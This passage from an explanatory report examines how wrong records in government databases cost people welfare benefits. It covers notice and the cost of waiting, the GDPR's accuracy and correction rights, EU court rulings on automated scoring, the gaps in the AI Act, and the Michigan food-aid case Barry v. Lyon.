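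Some people never receive the notice. Letters sent to registered addresses in the Netherlands would miss young people more often than pensioners, because young people's addresses are wrong more often. Others receive the letter but cannot read it, or, like Tina Pearson, take it for a scam. The Cour des comptes lists people who read French poorly or struggle with online forms among those who give up on the *prime d'activité*. Many of them need a face-to-face appointment, which is hard to attend if they live far from an office.

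An agency can measure the problem by visiting a random sample of people who did not reply. It can also get more replies by phoning or texting people before the deadline. American election officials face the same uncertainty when a flagged voter ignores a letter.

### The cost of waiting

Agencies object that notice lets wrong payments continue, an argument Justice Hugo Black made in his dissent in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. He expected the government would seldom recover money from poor people who lost their hearings. He also warned that if removing people became slow and expensive, officials would investigate applicants more thoroughly before admitting them, and needy families would wait longer for help.

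The majority accepted that some money would be lost, but replied that the state could limit the loss by holding hearings promptly. The size of the loss depends on the quality of the flags. Suppose an agency flags people who all receive the same monthly benefit, and *q* is the share who are eligible. Waiting a month pays one month's benefit to the other 1 − *q*. Stopping at once withholds the benefit from the eligible people for the *m* months it takes them to get it back. More money goes astray by stopping first when:

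*q* × *m* > 1 − *q*

If 60% of the flagged people are eligible, as in HMRC's first rollout, stopping the benefit first is worse even if the agency restores it within a month. If only 20% are eligible, stopping first is worse when the agency takes more than four months to restore the benefit.

This comparison treats the two errors as equally bad, but there are reasons to consider either one worse. The agency eventually pays eligible families what it withheld, while it may never recover a wrong payment. But back pay three months later does not undo an eviction or a missed course of treatment.

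French experience suggests that most non-fraudulent overpayments can be recovered. Family benefits offices recover 87% of them within two years, according to the report to the Assemblée nationale. They mostly deduct the money from later benefits, which also makes some people afraid to claim. The state auditors, using a different method, estimate that 53% of fraudulent overpayments are recovered after four years.

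The sums are larger in Medicaid, where the group subject to the work requirement costs about $200 billion a year, or roughly $830 a month per person. Keeping an ineligible person covered from 10 March to 31 May would cost around $2,200. The public pays that for each ineligible person who does not respond, so a state has a financial reason to search its data well and send notices promptly.

Notice works worst against organised fraud, where a letter to an invented claimant warns the gang without protecting any eligible person. An agency with specific evidence that a claimant does not exist has good reason to stop payment at once, provided a real person can get it restarted quickly. A match with the death register is not enough on its own, because some people listed there are alive.

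## Legal duties to keep records accurate and to correct them

If Kamala lived in the European Union, both the transport office and the food department would be legally responsible for the data they use about her family. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, places most of its duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data. The transport office is the controller of the vehicle register. The food department also becomes a controller when it copies the register to check ration cards, so it is responsible for the data it uses even if another office made the mistake.

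The GDPR has much weaker rules on the two offices' duties to each other, and a family can still end up going back and forth between them.

### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

Article 5 requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies even if nobody has lost a benefit or complained. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not explicitly require controllers to test their data, but they must be able to demonstrate that they comply. That would be hard for a food department that had never measured the errors in the vehicle register it relies on.

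Whether an entry is accurate depends on its purpose. Suppose again that the van is in Selvam's name only because his employer asked him to sign. The entry is accurate for the transport office's purpose, which is to know who must pay the vehicle tax. If the food department then records that the family owns a vehicle, that record is false, and the food department must correct it, not the transport office. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, so the same reasoning applies to HMRC's conclusion that Maria, the Belfast mother who flew to Italy, had emigrated.

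Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The controller must respond within a month, or three if the request is complex. This right usually helps people only after an error has harmed them, because they seldom look up their entries until they lose something.

Article 18 can work earlier, because it lets a person demand that a controller stop using a disputed entry while checking it, with an exception for important public interests. If the food department wrote to Kamala's family before acting, Selvam could dispute the van entry, and the department would normally have to set it aside while it checked. If the family learned of the problem at the ration shop, the department would already have made its decision, and setting the entry aside would not by itself restore the grain.

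Article 19 requires a controller that corrects an entry to tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Selvam got the vehicle register corrected, the transport office would have to tell the food department. But public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry do not count as recipients, so an agency that had looked up only Selvam's entry might not be told. The article also does not require an agency that receives a correction to reopen its past decisions.

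The duty to notify also covers only recipients of the data, not its source. If a food inspector visits the family and sees no van, the department must correct its own data, but Article 19 does not require it to tell the transport office that supplied the data. Dutch law closes this gap for the population register by requiring public bodies to report well-founded doubts about an entry to the municipality, but this works only if an official looks closely enough at the case to have a doubt.

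People can also claim compensation under Article 82. If several controllers are responsible for damage caused by the same processing, each is liable for all of the damage, and they can divide the cost among themselves afterwards. This would protect Kamala if the two offices blamed each other, but they could argue that keeping a register and deciding on grain are separate processing.

### What a register keeper can demand as proof

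A register keeper can frustrate the right to correction by demanding evidence that people don't have. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this in *Deldits*. An Iranian identified as VP received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of their transgender identity, which medical certificates confirmed. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female. When VP asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because VP had not proved they had undergone surgery, according to the Court's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025).

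The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled in March 2025 that a public register keeper must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity. The keeper may reasonably ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, and the court noted that a medical certificate can be enough, but it may never demand proof of surgery. The court also held that a state can restrict the right to correction only through legislation, and Hungary's requirement for proof of surgery appeared to be only an administrative practice. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) reproduces the relevant paragraphs.

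In the EU, Selvam could use this ruling against a transport office that accepted only the dealer's papers. If no legislation required those papers and he had other good evidence of the sale, such as a bank record of the payment, the office would find it hard to justify refusing him. But the court objected to the surgery requirement partly because of the right to physical integrity, and judges may be more tolerant of paperwork requirements for a van.

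The ruling came more than ten years after the wrong entry and about three years after VP's request, and the Hungarian court still had to apply it to VP's case. Other people with the same problem may now get a correction sooner.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This covers simple database rules as well as trained models. Taken alone, it would prevent the food department from stopping Kamala's grain because of a flag that no official had examined.

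However, a country may authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Enqvist (2023) explains in *Striking the Balance* that governments can use this exception extensively for social security because legislation regulates social security closely. Sweden has paid its general child allowance automatically since 1979, and software decides about 99% of cases under its dental care subsidy. The Swedish systems can stop and hand over a case if data are missing or a reliability score is low. This catches incomplete records but can miss a false entry that is complete and looks reliable.

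The exception leaves open who is responsible when one body produces a flag and another acts on it. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for more information, but the agency withheld details of its method as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the ruling, explains that SCHUFA calculated the score but did not grant or refuse the loan.

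The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, people could be left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a central department or company that flags benefit claimants for local offices to remove. The reasoning fits flags and risk scores better than register entries, because SCHUFA evaluated OQ, whereas a transport office only records who has a vehicle. The court did not specify how much reliance is enough. An official who approves every flag unread would probably rely on the flags enough, while one who visits each family and often overrules the flag would not. National law can still authorise automated benefit decisions,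 so the ruling does more to settle who is responsible for them than to prevent them.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company making such an assessment must describe how it used the customer's data clearly enough for them to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

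For Kamala, a good explanation would be that her household lost its card because the vehicle register lists a van under Selvam's name, and that it would have kept the card without that entry. Bismillah Bee needed a non-profit's help to find out which car Telangana had attributed to her family. The court also held that a company cannot refuse to give an explanation just by claiming trade secrets. It must show the protected information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, so it would not have given Amnesty International's researchers access to Telangana's software.

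These rights help only people who know about them and can use them. Ranchordás (2024) argues in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* that administrative law has become invisible to many citizens as service counters close and forms move online. She does not think many more exceptions and longer deadlines are the answer, because they would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law.

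### The AI Act's duties and what they miss

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) covers these uses in a separate section. The table shows the stage of a decision at which each of the main duties applies.

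| Duty | Who must comply | When it helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make training and test data as free of errors as possible | Developer | Before use | Live register entries about claimants |
| Use relevant and representative input data | Deciding agency, for data it controls | Before the decision | Whether each entry is true |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Deciding agency | Before first use | Any fixed test of register accuracy |
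| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deciding agency | After the first errors, before later ones | Errors that nobody notices |
| Explain an individual decision | Deciding agency | After the decision | Correction of the register |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out in full the rule on input data, which matters most for wrong records. A vehicle register can be relevant to a vehicle rule and represent the population well, yet be wrong about Selvam. The food department could also argue that it does not control the data, because the transport office keeps the register. The AI Act gives the register keeper no duties in that role, so the GDPR governs responsibility for the accuracy of the entry.

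The impact assessment could do more to expose register errors. Before first using a system, a public authority must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee the system, and what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. An authority that took this seriously would measure register errors and test a sample of flags, but others could write only a general paragraph about data quality.

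These duties may not apply at all to many of the systems described so far. The first condition in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) is that the system must be an AI system. The act defines this as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A query that finds ration cards linked to a four-wheeler would probably fall outside the definition. According to Enqvist, Swedish benefit automation consists mostly of such rule-based systems, and officials mainly use machine learning for supporting tasks such as fraud detection.

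The exclusion makes some sense because a database rule lacks some of the risks that led the EU to regulate AI, such as unpredictable behaviour. But Enqvist points out that wrong data can affect a rule-based decision more directly than one based on statistical patterns. Under a vehicle rule, one false entry is enough to produce a wrong decision. Because of the exclusion, the AI Act could apply to a trained linkage model but not to a crude rule like the one Crosscheck used to link American voters.

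Even a trained linkage model might avoid the strictest rules, because the act exempts some preparatory tools unless they profile people. Its developer could argue that the model only does preparatory work for an assessment by officials, but would have to document this reasoning and register the system.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For benefit systems, they now begin on 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the act only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 therefore gets 32 months longer to comply than one that starts a month later.

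The amendments to the *EU AI Act* did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation even when an official makes the final decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them does not apply until December 2027. Until then, claimants would have difficulty relying on Article 86, and the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

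One of the 2026 amendments already allows agencies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity to look for bias in an AI system. They could test, for example, whether a linkage model makes more false links for people from a religious minority. The amendment does not require such tests.

### Barry v. Lyon: food aid and false warrants

American law has no equivalent of the GDPR that binds every public body, so people who lose benefits over a wrong record often have to rely on the constitutional right to due process. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that right in a case where a benefits agency blamed another body's records.

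Federal law denies food aid to people fleeing felony charges. Michigan applied a broader rule, excluding anybody with an outstanding felony warrant. Its software checked benefit recipients against the state police's warrant database and, when it found a match, closed the case and generated a notice. The federal matching act did not cover this comparison between two state lists.

Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man in Detroit, received $186 a month in food aid. In December 2012 the state told him the aid would stop because of a "criminal justice disqualification" and that he should contact the police. His mother took him to a police station, where an officer fingerprinted him and confirmed he had no criminal history there. In January 2013 a judge in the benefits system ordered the state to continue his aid. In May his caseworker found a warrant still in the database and closed the case again,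 as procedure required.

The state told Barry's lawyer which warrant was responsible only after Barry sued in July. About 25 years earlier, Barry's brother had given police Walter's name as his own when they arrested him. Barry won a second benefits hearing in September 2013, and the following month an official wrote that the warrant information would be removed. It was still in the database in September 2014.

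Another claimant, Donitha Copeland, lost the aid because of a warrant for writing bad cheques in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. She had already reported identity theft, but she spent eight hours in jail before photographs cleared her. Kenneth Anderson's warrant concerned drugs that belonged to his nephew. He needed oxygen around the clock and could not walk unassisted, so the warrant was poor evidence that he was fleeing.

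The court ruled against the state on both the exclusion rule and the notice. Federal law required that the person be fleeing and that the police be actively looking for them, and a warrant alone did not show either. The notice was inadequate because it did not identify the household member concerned, the warrant or the police force that had issued it. The state had told its staff not to reveal this information, and the police could not always work out which warrant was the cause. Barry had a right to a hearing, but the notice gave him little idea what to argue there.

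The appeal court rejected Michigan's argument that the real cause of the harm was the wrong police data and the claimants' failure to challenge it. It agreed with the trial court that the warrant records had not harmed the claimants until the benefits agency used them to take away their food aid. An agency that acts on another body's data is therefore responsible for how it uses that data, even if it cannot correct it.

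The trial court barred the state from disqualifying people automatically because of a warrant alone and required it to send adequate notices, which protects people before they lose aid. The remedy came late for those who had already lost it. The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* puts the class at about 20,000 people eligible for past or future aid, and the back payments at an estimated $60 million. That is an average of at least $3,000 for each person owed money, or about 16 months of Barry's benefit. The ACLU was still negotiating payments with the state in 2018, and the case closed in 2021. India's Supreme Court also ordered field checks in Telangana only years after the state had cancelled the food cards.

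A federal rule that took effect in November 2015 also protects people earlier in the process. Under its main test, a state must establish that there is a felony warrant, that the person knew about it or should have expected it, that they acted to avoid arrest, and that the police are actively looking for them. This test would not have disqualified Barry, even with his brother's warrant still in the database.
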